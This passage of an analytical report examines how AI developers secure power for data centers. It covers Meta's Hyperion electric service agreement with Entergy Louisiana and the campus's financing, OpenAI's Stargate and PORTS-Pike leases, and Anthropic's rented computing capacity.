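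Earthjustice has an interest in the subject because it represents the NAACP in the lawsuit against xAI, but other researchers have reached similar totals. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, tracked 181 GW worldwide in November, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The total covers every kind of data center, and BloombergNEF presented it as a measure of potential, not a forecast.

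Much less of this capacity has equipment, and less still is running:

| Stage | Capacity | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in the US | 177 GW | Earthjustice and Better Data Center Project, October 2026 |
| Binding equipment orders | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Under construction in the US | 15.8 GW | Cleanview, cited by Newsroom America, November 2026 |
| Operating in the US | 4.9 GW | Cleanview, cited by Newsroom America, November 2026 |

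Orders therefore cover at most about 42% of the planned capacity, while projects that are running or under construction make up 12%. The share with equipment is probably lower than the order figure, because some buyers have ordered turbines without a site for them. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market, supplied partly by failed projects.

Permits are harder to add up, and a permit alone is weak evidence of secured power. In Texas, one developer paid $900 and waited less than four weeks for approval of a 560 MW fuel-cell plant. The approval did not require a tenant, financing or a gas supply. At the Nexus Hubbard campus, the developer applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, but its known gas contract could fuel only about 750 MW.

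A project can also have a customer but lack a permit. Nebius, a cloud company, signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft in September 2025 for computing capacity in New Jersey, most of which depended on a 400 MW gas plant. Nebius struggled to get an air permit and switched to 328 MW of fuel cells. Fermi America has the opposite problem at its Project Matador site in Texas, where Cleanview found in June 2026 that construction had stopped for months because the company had no tenant and could not raise the money to continue.

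The operating total depends on whether a firm measures IT capacity or generator capacity. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. With a PUE of 1.4 and a modest number of spares, 3 GW of computers would need close to 5 GW of generators, so their forecast is consistent with Cleanview's 4.9 GW.

In June 2026, Cleanview counted 2 GW in operation and expected 3 GW by the end of the year. It projected 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The low end assumed that many projects would run late, and the high end that every project with a signed tenant would finish on time. By November 2026, its operating count had almost reached 5 GW, a year early. Either developers built faster than Cleanview expected, or the later count includes generators that the earlier one left out.

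## Power supplied by a utility under a dedicated agreement

A developer that doesn't want to run its own power plant can ask the local utility to build one. This is slower than installing turbines beside the data center, but the utility handles fuel, permits and maintenance, and the rest of the grid serves as backup. Meta did this for Hyperion, the campus it is building in Richland Parish in northeast Louisiana. The project has prompted a long public argument about who pays for the plants if Meta leaves.

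### What an electric service agreement commits each side to

An electric service agreement (ESA) is a contract between a utility and a large customer. The utility commits to serve a stated load, and if it lacks the plants or lines, it has to build them or buy power elsewhere. The customer accepts a fixed term, a minimum monthly payment however little electricity it uses, and a charge for leaving early. The customer may also have to provide collateral, such as a guaranty from a richer company. Many utilities now set standard terms like these for all very large customers.

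The minimum payment protects the utility's other customers. A utility recovers the cost of a power plant through its rates over several decades, so if a data center stood half empty and paid only for the electricity it used, households and factories would have to cover the rest of the cost.

A state commission usually has to approve the arrangement, but its approval may not cover every part. The Louisiana Public Service Commission decided whether the new plants were in the public interest, which determines whether the utility can charge customers for them. Under the settlement it adopted, attached to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), certifying the plants does not approve the ESA or any of its terms.

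### The first three plants for Hyperion

Entergy Louisiana, which has 1.1 million customers, applied in October 2024 to build three 754 MW combined-cycle gas plants, for a total of 2,262 MW. It expected them to cost $3.2 billion. Two are in Richland Parish and the third is in Killona, near New Orleans. A Louisiana utility normally has to invite competing offers before it builds, but a settlement exempted Entergy, and S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) attributes the exemption to the need for speed.

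The commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association signed the settlement with Entergy. Consumer advocates and a group of industrial electricity users opposed it. The commission approved the settlement on August 20, 2025, with one commissioner, Davante Lewis, voting against.

Under the settlement, the three plants belong to the system that serves all of Entergy's customers. Hyperion will draw its power from the grid, in front of the meter, so Meta doesn't need the spare generators that an off-grid site has to install. The arrangement is tied much more closely to one place than Meta's nuclear contracts, because Entergy has to deliver the power to the campus.

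Entergy has started building the two Richland Parish plants, which will have a combined capacity of about 1,500 MW, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state of the art generation*. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that by November 2026 one of the plants for Meta was over its original budget. When the plants are finished, the commission will review whether Entergy managed the work prudently, and Entergy can recover the costs that pass that review.

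In February 2026, Entergy expected the electric service agreement to take effect that December. The utility was still building plants in November, so the first electricity will have to come from its existing system or from purchases. Under the settlement, the commission would consider any purchased capacity separately.

### A 15-year contract for 30-year plants

The ESA runs for 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years each. Entergy says it set the minimum monthly charges high enough to cover the yearly cost of the new infrastructure during the contract, but it will spread the cost of the plants over 30 years. If Entergy recovered the original $3.2 billion in equal yearly amounts, $1.6 billion would still be unrecovered after 15 years.

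The Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists have made this mismatch their main objection. Their witness Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant, told the commission that other customers might have to pay for plants they don't need. How much they would pay depends on when the data center leaves and whether Entergy needs the generation for something else by then.

Entergy replied that a company with so much invested in the campus could reasonably be expected to stay. Dana Shelton, a lawyer for the commission's staff, later added that a customer of this size would help pay for storm repairs and the aging grid. Both points are reasonable, and a 15-year-old gas plant would still be useful if demand in Louisiana were growing. But the extensions are optional, and a company's plans for 2026 don't reliably predict how much computing it will want in 2041.

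### The Blue Owl financing

Two months after the commission's vote, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to own the campus. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), filed for the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the deal using reporting from the Wall Street Journal and a credit rating. Blue Owl invested about $3 billion for an 80% stake, and Meta kept 20%. A new company, Beignet Investor, borrowed $27 billion for the project.

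Meta now rents the campus through a series of four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. Beignet would then sell the campus. If the sale didn't raise enough to repay the bondholders and Blue Owl, Meta would pay the difference.

That promise protects the investors, and the two groups wanted to know whether electricity customers were equally well protected. Laidley LLC, which Meta had created to own the data center, signed the ESA. Beignet now owns Laidley, and neither has substantial assets apart from the campus. If Laidley stopped paying, Entergy would have to rely on a guaranty from Meta.

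The groups argued that this guaranty might no longer be enforceable, since Meta had signed it as Laidley's parent company. They also objected that the guaranty was capped, and that a tenant who could leave after four years undermined a 15-year contract. They asked the commission to investigate and to review whether Entergy had acted prudently.

The commission heard the motion on February 25, 2026. The groups' lawyer, Susan Miller, also objected that the guaranty covered only Laidley's contributions to construction costs and didn't mention the ESA, according to the transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, *LPSC B&E Open Session*, 2026).

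Larry Hand, speaking for Entergy, agreed and said this was deliberate. Laidley has to deliver a series of guaranties from Meta that increase as Entergy spends more. Laidley must provide the last one, which has to cover the ESA, before the agreement takes effect. "If they don't deliver that guaranty on time, they don't get electricity," Hand said. He estimated that Laidley's cash and Meta's guaranty together exceeded Entergy's spending so far by several hundred million dollars.

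Entergy's lawyer, Skylar Rosenbloom, said that the word "parent" appeared only in the document's title and that Meta was bound regardless of who owned Laidley. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, agreed and added that if a guaranty was not delivered, Entergy, not its customers, would bear the loss under the settlement. Shelton said she had read an opinion from a New York law firm confirming that the guaranty was enforceable.

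The staff considered the motion a late request to reopen the case and saw no new evidence that justified doing so. The commission took no action. Lewis, who had voted against the plants, said the guaranty appeared to offer significant protection, though he still had questions about Blue Owl.

Entergy had the stronger argument about the lease. The lease and the ESA are separate contracts, so if Meta moved out in 2033, Laidley would still owe minimum payments for about eight more years, backed by Meta's guaranty. But in February the most important guaranty did not yet exist, and the limit on the earlier one was confidential. Entergy's argument also applies only to the first 15 years and doesn't address the cost that remains when the contract ends.

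The financing also affects how firmly Meta holds the power. Meta leases the campus, and an investment fund owns most of it. The utility's contract is with the campus's owner, so if Meta gave up its lease, the electricity would stay with the site and another AI company could rent the site.

### Seven more plants and the 5 GW ambition

On March 25, 2026, Entergy applied to build seven more combined-cycle plants with over 5,200 MW of capacity, about 240 miles of high-voltage lines, and batteries at three sites under a second agreement with Meta, according to Madison Journal's *Filing notice*. Entergy says that Meta will pay for all of it and that other customers will save about $2 billion over 20 years, on top of $650 million from the first agreement. Meta also committed to help fund up to 2,500 MW of renewable generation.

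The new plants would serve a second data center, known as Evest, beside the first. In the same announcement, Meta's Rachel Peterson said the Richland Parish site had "the potential to scale up to 5GW". She said the expansion needed several things before it could go ahead, including Entergy's application. The 5 GW is therefore announced capacity, and Meta did not say whether it meant IT power or facility power.

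Epoch AI projected in November 2026 that Hyperion would have 1,632 MW of IT power when finished in 2028. The figures are easier to compare side by side:

| Measure | Capacity | Level in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's projection for 2028, IT power | 1,632 MW | Under construction |
| The same projection as facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.2 | About 1,960 MW | Under construction |
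| First three gas plants, plant output | 2,262 MW | Approved, with at least two under construction |
| Meta's ambition, scale not stated | 5,000 MW | Announced |
| All ten gas plants, plant output | Over 7,460 MW | Seven still need approval |

The three approved plants could supply the 1,960 MW that Epoch AI projects for the campus, with about 300 MW to spare. At a PUE of 1.4, however, the campus would need slightly more than the plants produce. Meta's 5 GW figure is two and a half times Epoch AI's projection if it refers to facility power, and three times if it refers to IT power.

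The two figures probably don't conflict. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, while the larger figure depends on plants that Entergy doesn't yet have permission to build. Entergy expects construction on the expansion to last until 2031. For a training run in 2028, Hyperion should count as roughly a 2 GW site.

It is less clear why a 5 GW campus would need 7.5 GW of gas plants. If the 5 GW refers only to IT power, a PUE of 1.2 would bring the total to 6 GW, and utilities also need some capacity in reserve. Outsiders can't check the calculation because Meta has not released the analysis behind its demand. In July 2026 an administrative law judge ordered the company to hand over evidence for how much electricity the data center will need and how many jobs it will create (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026).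 In August the commissioners voted three to one to overrule the judge (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*).

The expansion also makes the earlier dispute over costs more consequential. Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026) puts the cost of the ten plants at more than $16 billion and says they would increase Entergy Louisiana's gas capacity by nearly 70%. Subtracting the original $3.2 billion implies that the seven new plants would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,400 for the first three. If Meta left, Entergy might find other uses for 2.3 GW, but doing so for 7.5 GW would be far harder.

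In *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), a study for the research institute IEEFA, Kunkel further objects that even if Meta pays for the plants, burning so much more gas could raise its price for everyone, and that the project may require new pipelines. A minimum payment to the utility doesn't compensate other customers for higher gas prices. Kunkel has testified against the project, so she is not neutral, but her objection applies to any contract that covers only the customer's own plants and lines.

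The commission is reviewing the seven plants under a faster procedure, which an executive order by Governor Jeff Landry made possible. It voted four to one in April to use the procedure and decide in December (Louisiana Radio Network, 2026). Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan thought this schedule left enough time to review the plan. Opponents say the commission adopted the procedure without telling the public, and they have asked a judge to stop the December 16 vote (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, December 2, 2026). Until the commission approves the plants, the expansion fails the permit test for secured power.

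### New Carlisle, Fairwater and Prometheus

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, gets its electricity from Indiana Michigan Power. The utility is a subsidiary of American Electric Power, one of the two companies that objected to Amazon's original plan at Susquehanna. New Carlisle is the best evidence that a utility can deliver a gigawatt to one AI site. At a PUE of 1.2, its 1,037 MW of operating IT power in November 2026 would require more than 1.2 GW of facility power.

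The campus needs another 888 MW of IT power to reach the 1,925 MW that Epoch AI projects for 2028. Amazon would have to add about 36 MW a month to get there by the end of that year. New Carlisle has grown by an average of about 38 MW a month since June 2025, so Amazon and the utility would meet the projection if they kept up their present pace.

We Energies, the local utility, serves Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, which would require about 2.7 GW of facility power. That is more than the three plants approved for Hyperion could produce.

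Fairwater Wisconsin was not among the five largest operating sites in late November 2026, so it had less than the fifth-largest site's 636 MW. It therefore has to add over 1,600 MW of IT power in about 19 months, or more than 80 MW a month, which is over twice New Carlisle's rate. The utility would have to bring new supply and substations into service just as quickly, which makes Fairwater's date less certain than New Carlisle's.

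Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio uses both grid power and on-site gas plants. Meta's agreement with Williams covers power and pipeline infrastructure reportedly worth $1.6 billion (Buntz, 2026, *White House wins pledge from tech firms*).

Prometheus had 676 MW of operating IT power in late November 2026, or about 810 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Williams's Socrates South plant could supply 200 MW, about a quarter of that. The other 600 MW or so has to come from the grid or from other generators on the site. The campus can therefore run more than its utility connection alone could supply.

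### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, the White House announced that seven companies had signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They promised to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades the sites require. They agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the infrastructure built for them whether or not they use the electricity. They also promised to coordinate with grid operators to provide backup generation in emergencies, and to hire and train local workers.

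The companies signed when many communities were blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. In PJM's last three capacity auctions, forecasts of data center demand accounted for $21.3 billion, or 45%, of the costs, according to the region's independent market monitor. Customers throughout the region share those costs, including people who live far from any data center.

The pledge appears to be voluntary. Buntz mentions no penalty for breaking it and no agency to enforce it, and leaves open whether it changes policy or formalizes what the companies were already doing. The obligation to pay becomes enforceable when a company signs a contract with a utility or a state commission writes it into an order.

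Hyperion's first agreement included most of the pledge's main elements seven months earlier: new plants, contributions to the grid and a minimum payment. The difficult questions about that agreement are how long the payments last and who guarantees them, and a general promise to pay doesn't answer either. The pledge also doesn't give the signers any new supply, so a company that promises to bring its own generation still has to find a utility or developer that can build it.

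## OpenAI's leased campuses

OpenAI signed the White House pledge, but other companies find the electricity for most of its American campuses. These campuses are part of Stargate, a $500 billion program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI uses the computers there, but other companies own them, and often a third company owns the buildings.

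### Who owns what, and who bears the losses

At a typical Stargate site, a developer such as Crusoe or Vantage constructs the buildings and arranges the power. Oracle leases the buildings and installs the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing. In Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, SoftBank is due to own the hardware instead. Lenders finance the construction because they expect the rent from a long lease to repay them.

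If the power is late, the developer usually has interest to pay and no rent coming in. Its lenders have to wait as well, and a long enough delay could leave them with an unfinished building. Oladimeji (2025) quotes an Oracle filing that listed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, almost all for data centers and cloud capacity. The leases run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle expected them to start between December 2025 and May 2028.

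Oracle cannot charge OpenAI for computers that aren't running, and chips it has already bought lose value as Nvidia releases better ones. Even a site finished on time may cost Oracle money at first, because it may owe rent for part of the six months that Epoch AI allows between the completion of a building at Shackelford County and full operation. If power arrives late, OpenAI has to train its next model later or with fewer chips.

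If OpenAI left, Oracle would probably lose the most, because it would still owe the rent and have to find another customer for an enormous number of chips. The developer and its lenders would be safe as long as Oracle could pay. Oracle's own borrowing is expensive. In November 2026 it borrowed about $10 billion at interest rates of 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle also sold $9.9 billion of new shares, and then said it had all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. Its financing plan relies on customers paying in advance or supplying some of their own hardware, which would shift part of the risk back to them.

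Other electricity customers could also lose money if a utility builds for a campus that never opens. In November 2026 OpenAI promised "financial assurances" to protect them from canceled or delayed projects (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). How well the promise protects them depends on the specific terms OpenAI plans to publish for each site.

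### Abilene

The most advanced Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. Crusoe has put up eight buildings there, each designed for about 103 MW of IT power. Land clearing for the first two began in May 2024.

The campus uses both on-site gas and the grid. Five months before Stargate's public launch, Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant, and Texas approved it six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe then ordered ten turbines derived from jet engines. The campus needs almost 1.2 GW of facility power, so the permitted plant could supply less than a third of it.

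The grid has to supply the rest, some of it from local wind farms. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which Epoch AI judged large enough for the first two buildings. A second substation, with a capacity of 1 GW, looked nearly complete in January 2026 and complete in July.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe announcement and satellite images |
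| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State building filing and satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |

Epoch AI's corrected estimate of 0.3 GW of facility power for April 2026 corresponds to the 206 MW of IT power in the table. The November figure is four times as high, but Oracle has confirmed only 618 MW of it. Epoch AI inferred the other 206 MW from the pace of construction. In March 2026, building 8 looked about as far along as building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed both would need seven more months, which gave early November for building 8.

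That calculation has building 3 starting in April, but Epoch AI's own timeline now puts it in late May. With that later date, the same reasoning puts building 8 in late November. On November 20, Oracle still described construction at Abilene as close to completion. The campus therefore had 0.9 to 1.2 GW of facility power that month, depending on whether the last two buildings were running.

### The expansion that Microsoft took

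OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW of facility power. In March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a lease for another 600 MW there. Particle.news' *Oracle Reaffirms 4.5GW AI Build as Abilene Expansion Lease Falls Through*, an aggregator's summary of the coverage, attributes the decision to financing trouble, a winter failure of the liquid cooling, and a wait of about a year for power. OpenAI also preferred to build its next clusters with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

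Nvidia planned to follow Rubin with an improved version in 2027 and another generation in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* (2026). A customer that commits to a chip and then waits a year for electricity may therefore open a data center with chips that its rivals are already replacing.

Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" on March 9. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which Oracle defended progress on the existing campus and said it had finished leasing 4.5 GW of additional capacity for OpenAI. Neither point contradicts the report that the expansion would not go ahead. Epoch AI wrote in April that OpenAI had decided to put the capacity elsewhere and that Microsoft had since partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW.

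The 600 MW and the 900 MW are probably the same capacity, measured first as IT power and then as facility power. Facility power at Abilene is about 1.4 times IT power, so 600 MW of IT power would need roughly 860 MW of facility power. Crusoe seems to have lost little, since it had a new tenant within weeks. OpenAI gave up space beside its largest cluster, where it could most easily have linked more chips into one training run.

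### The other six Stargate sites

Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's April 2026 survey. The Shackelford and Milam dates are as of July, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives details for Milam. The Doña Ana completion date is as of September and comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. None of the six sites had any operating capacity when Epoch AI last reported on it.

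| Site | Developer | Power source | Projected facility power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | On-site gas engines | About 2 GW | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex | On-site fuel cells | 2.2–2.45 GW | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Mostly new generation and storage from SB Energy | 1.2 GW | End of 2028 |
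| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Grid, with 70% from solar, wind and batteries | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Grid (DTE Energy), with batteries | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | Probably grid | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown |

Some of these dates are cautious guesses. For Milam, Epoch AI estimated the start of 2028 from typical construction times, then added a year because delays are more likely than early finishes. Shackelford's dates are firmer because they are based on each building's completion date on file with the state of Texas. They imply 140 MW of IT power in August 2027 and 420 MW by that November.

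Shackelford's power supply also became much more certain in November 2026. Texas gave VoltaGrid, which will run the on-site plant, a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, up from 709 MW under its previous permit, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). If the campus needs 1,960 MW, about a quarter of the permitted capacity can serve as backup, close to the share at other off-grid sites. Gina Hinojosa, the state's governor-elect, campaigned on pausing data center permits, but she has said she cannot stop projects that already have them.

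Doña Ana is the least certain of the large sites. SemiAnalysis expects first power only in 2029 because of the fight over the site's gas pipeline. Oracle (2026) plans to install up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. In November, Epoch AI projected 1,750 MW of IT power for the finished campus, which at a PUE of 1.4 would require all 2.45 GW and leave no spares. The emissions permit was also still changing in October, when the project cut its requested emissions by 35% after public comments and a state environment department review, according to Oracle's *AI Data Centers*.

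OpenAI and Oracle planned a campus of "more than 1 gigawatt" in Saline Township, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025). By April 2026 workers were laying foundations, although some residents still opposed the project. Lordstown has fallen furthest behind its original date. The companies expected it to operate in 2026, according to E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites*. In April Epoch AI saw cleared land but no large data center under construction, and the town had banned future data centers.

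### The southern Ohio lease

OpenAI's largest lease is not at any of these seven sites. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW of IT power at the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The project calls for at least 10 GW of new generation. SB Energy expects the gas plants to cost $33 billion and the transmission lines $4.2 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

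The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, largely over lines and equipment the utility AEP already has. The rest requires new power plants and transmission lines, and construction is due to last until 2032. To reach 8 GW by the end of that year, SB Energy would have to add about 1.8 GW a year for four years. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, one of the fastest-growing in the country, has added less than 0.5 GW of IT power a year.

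Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) reports that only one project of about 2 GW, out of 9.2 GW of planned gas generation, has entered the permitting process. Its developer wants to start building in early 2027 and bring the plant into service in phases from the third quarter of 2028. AEP has chosen a route for a 50-mile, 765-kilovolt transmission line. Both the plant and the line need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. In July, the state's environmental agency found an application for a water-quality certificate incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species.

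OpenAI will pay rent only as SB Energy finishes capacity, so late power would hurt SB Energy and its lenders more than OpenAI financially. OpenAI says that development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. The agreement therefore gives OpenAI a claim on 8 GW only if that capacity is built. The 800 MW due in 2028 is much closer to being secured, because most of the equipment that will deliver it already exists.

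Nvidia's guarantees cover the separate risk that OpenAI stops paying. They apply to the first 4.25 GW of IT power, and Nvidia has an option to support roughly another 3.8 GW, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. If OpenAI missed its lease payments, or became insolvent and defaulted, SB Energy would look for a new tenant or a buyer. Nvidia would then pay the difference between what SB Energy recovered and a guaranteed minimum value, up to the $105 billion limit. Nvidia could also take over the lease. It is separately investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

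OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays under the guarantees, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Whatever bankrupted OpenAI might well reduce demand for data centers everywhere, leaving SB Energy with few replacement tenants and Nvidia with fewer buyers for its chips. Nvidia could therefore owe the most under the guarantees when its own sales were falling. The guarantees make it easier for SB Energy to borrow the money to build a power plant or a transmission line, but they don't get either built sooner.

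In Georgia, OpenAI is designing and developing Project Camellia itself instead of leasing from another operator, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). It holds its own contract with Georgia Power, and in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) it promises to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves the campus. It will also reduce its demand by up to 1 GW when the grid needs it, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center*. This arrangement gives OpenAI a direct claim on the electricity, but no developer or cloud company would absorb the loss if the campus is late. The financing had not been settled in July 2026, so OpenAI could still bring in a partner to share that risk.

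### Ahead of schedule or behind it

On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. It had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. At the time, Stargate had about 0.3 GW of facility power in operation, all at Abilene.

The two figures are compatible because OpenAI was counting commitments. In September 2025, Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* described the target as a milestone for funding and commitments, and said the partners had not published power-up dates for individual sites. The count of commitments is also hard to check. Epoch AI's seven sites totaled a little over 9 GW that April, so OpenAI must have included capacity elsewhere or measured some sites differently.

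OpenAI was also comparing itself with the easier of two deadlines. In September 2025 the partners aimed to commit the 10 GW by the end of that year, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). More than 3 GW was added between late January and late April 2026, so the January total would have been below 10 GW unless the April total was above 13 GW.

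Cleanview found that Crusoe opened Abilene's first two buildings within 12 months of starting vertical construction, faster than any other project it had measured. The next two were due in March 2026 but were not online in June. Oracle (2025) had promised all eight buildings by mid-2026, and by September it had delivered six. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which gets its power from the grid, passed 1 GW in March. Cleanview put that at five times Abilene's capacity, while Epoch AI's estimates of IT power give a ratio of 4.4.

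Abilene was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. Cleanview puts the usual cost of a building with power but no chips at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt brings in $10–12 billion a year in revenue. At that rate, the extra $8–10 billion would pay for itself if on-site gas brought the power forward by eight to twelve months.

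Whether it did so at Abilene is unclear. The existing substation could supply the two buildings that opened quickly, while only half of the gas turbines were in place when the first one started. The later buildings depended on both the new 1 GW substation and the gas plant. Cleanview blames the strategy of building private power plants. In partial support, The Information reported that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter, but that doesn't establish why buildings 3 and 4 were late. Cleanview's comparison also rests on a single operating Stargate campus.

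Since then Abilene has been catching up. Oracle confirmed about 200 MW of IT power there in April and 618 MW in September. That is an increase of roughly 90 MW a month, more than twice New Carlisle's average pace. Abilene was behind schedule, but its recent growth is among the fastest of any AI site.

The schedule for the unfinished campuses is also disputed. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. An Oracle spokesman, quoted in Stocktwits' *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*, said that no site needed to meet its contracts had been delayed. The contract dates are not public, so a site could open later than the companies first suggested without breaching a contract. The delays at SoftBank's sites are clearer. OpenAI had said that Milam and Lordstown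 could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI now expects Milam at the end of 2028 and has no date for Lordstown.

OpenAI executive Denise Dresser told employees in 2026 that acting early on computing had given the company "a real structural advantage" over Anthropic. Early commitments do help, but OpenAI said in its April statement that "what matters is capacity coming online at scale, on time", and by that standard most of the advantage is still to come. Apart from Abilene, the only Stargate capacity for which Epoch AI gives a date before 2028 is the first three buildings at Shackelford. Those buildings and a completed Abilene would give OpenAI about 1.2 GW of IT power, or nearly 1.8 GW of facility power, at two sites 20 km apart.

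## Computing capacity rented by the gigawatt

OpenAI at least knows from its leases which buildings its computers will occupy. A developer can also rent computers that another company has already installed and powered, without dealing with a utility. Anthropic owns almost none of its computers and has grown mainly this way. One of its suppliers, SpaceX, trains a competing model.

### What the contract covers

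A contract for rented computing usually specifies the chips, the delivery date, the price and the term. Google signed one with SpaceX on June 5, 2026. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or $30.4 billion in all, for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. SpaceX had until September 30 to deliver, plus a month's grace. After that, Google could cancel or take fewer chips at a lower price.

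SpaceX controls the sites and the power supply for the chips. It chose the sites, found the turbines, applied for the air permits and arranged the grid connection. When the contract ends, the tenant can move its models and data elsewhere, but SpaceX keeps the sites and the power supply, which it can use for another customer or for its own models.

At Project Camellia, by contrast, OpenAI holds the utility contract itself, so it can replace the chips as often as it likes without losing its power supply.

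Rented computers work the same as owned ones while the rental lasts. Anthropic, for example, has sole use of a gigawatt campus at New Carlisle that Amazon owns.

### Anthropic's suppliers

OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW of IT power because the estimate comes from a competitor. Anthropic signed for far more in 2026. The Amazon and Google amounts below come from inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*, and Amazon's 2026 target comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The AMD terms come from *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, and the Nscale terms come from Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

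| Supplier | Contracted capacity (mostly without a stated scale) | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Target of 1 GW in 2026; the contract runs for ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | 2027 to 2031 |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW of chips | 2027 |
| Nscale, West Virginia | About 460 MW | Late 2027 |
| SpaceX | More than 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | From May 2026 |

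Like OpenAI's chip agreements, the AMD deal includes no building or electricity.

The prices of Anthropic's contracts with several other suppliers are better known than the amounts of power they cover. Anthropic has committed $31 billion to Microsoft, according to another issue of Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), and signed a $50 billion agreement with Fluidstack. CoreWeave became a supplier in April 2026. Channel Insider also lists a $10 billion contract with Volta in Norway and a 20-year, $9.1 billion contract with Riot Platforms. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay $35 billion for about 350 MW at a site Hut 8 is developing in Nueces County, Texas, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*.

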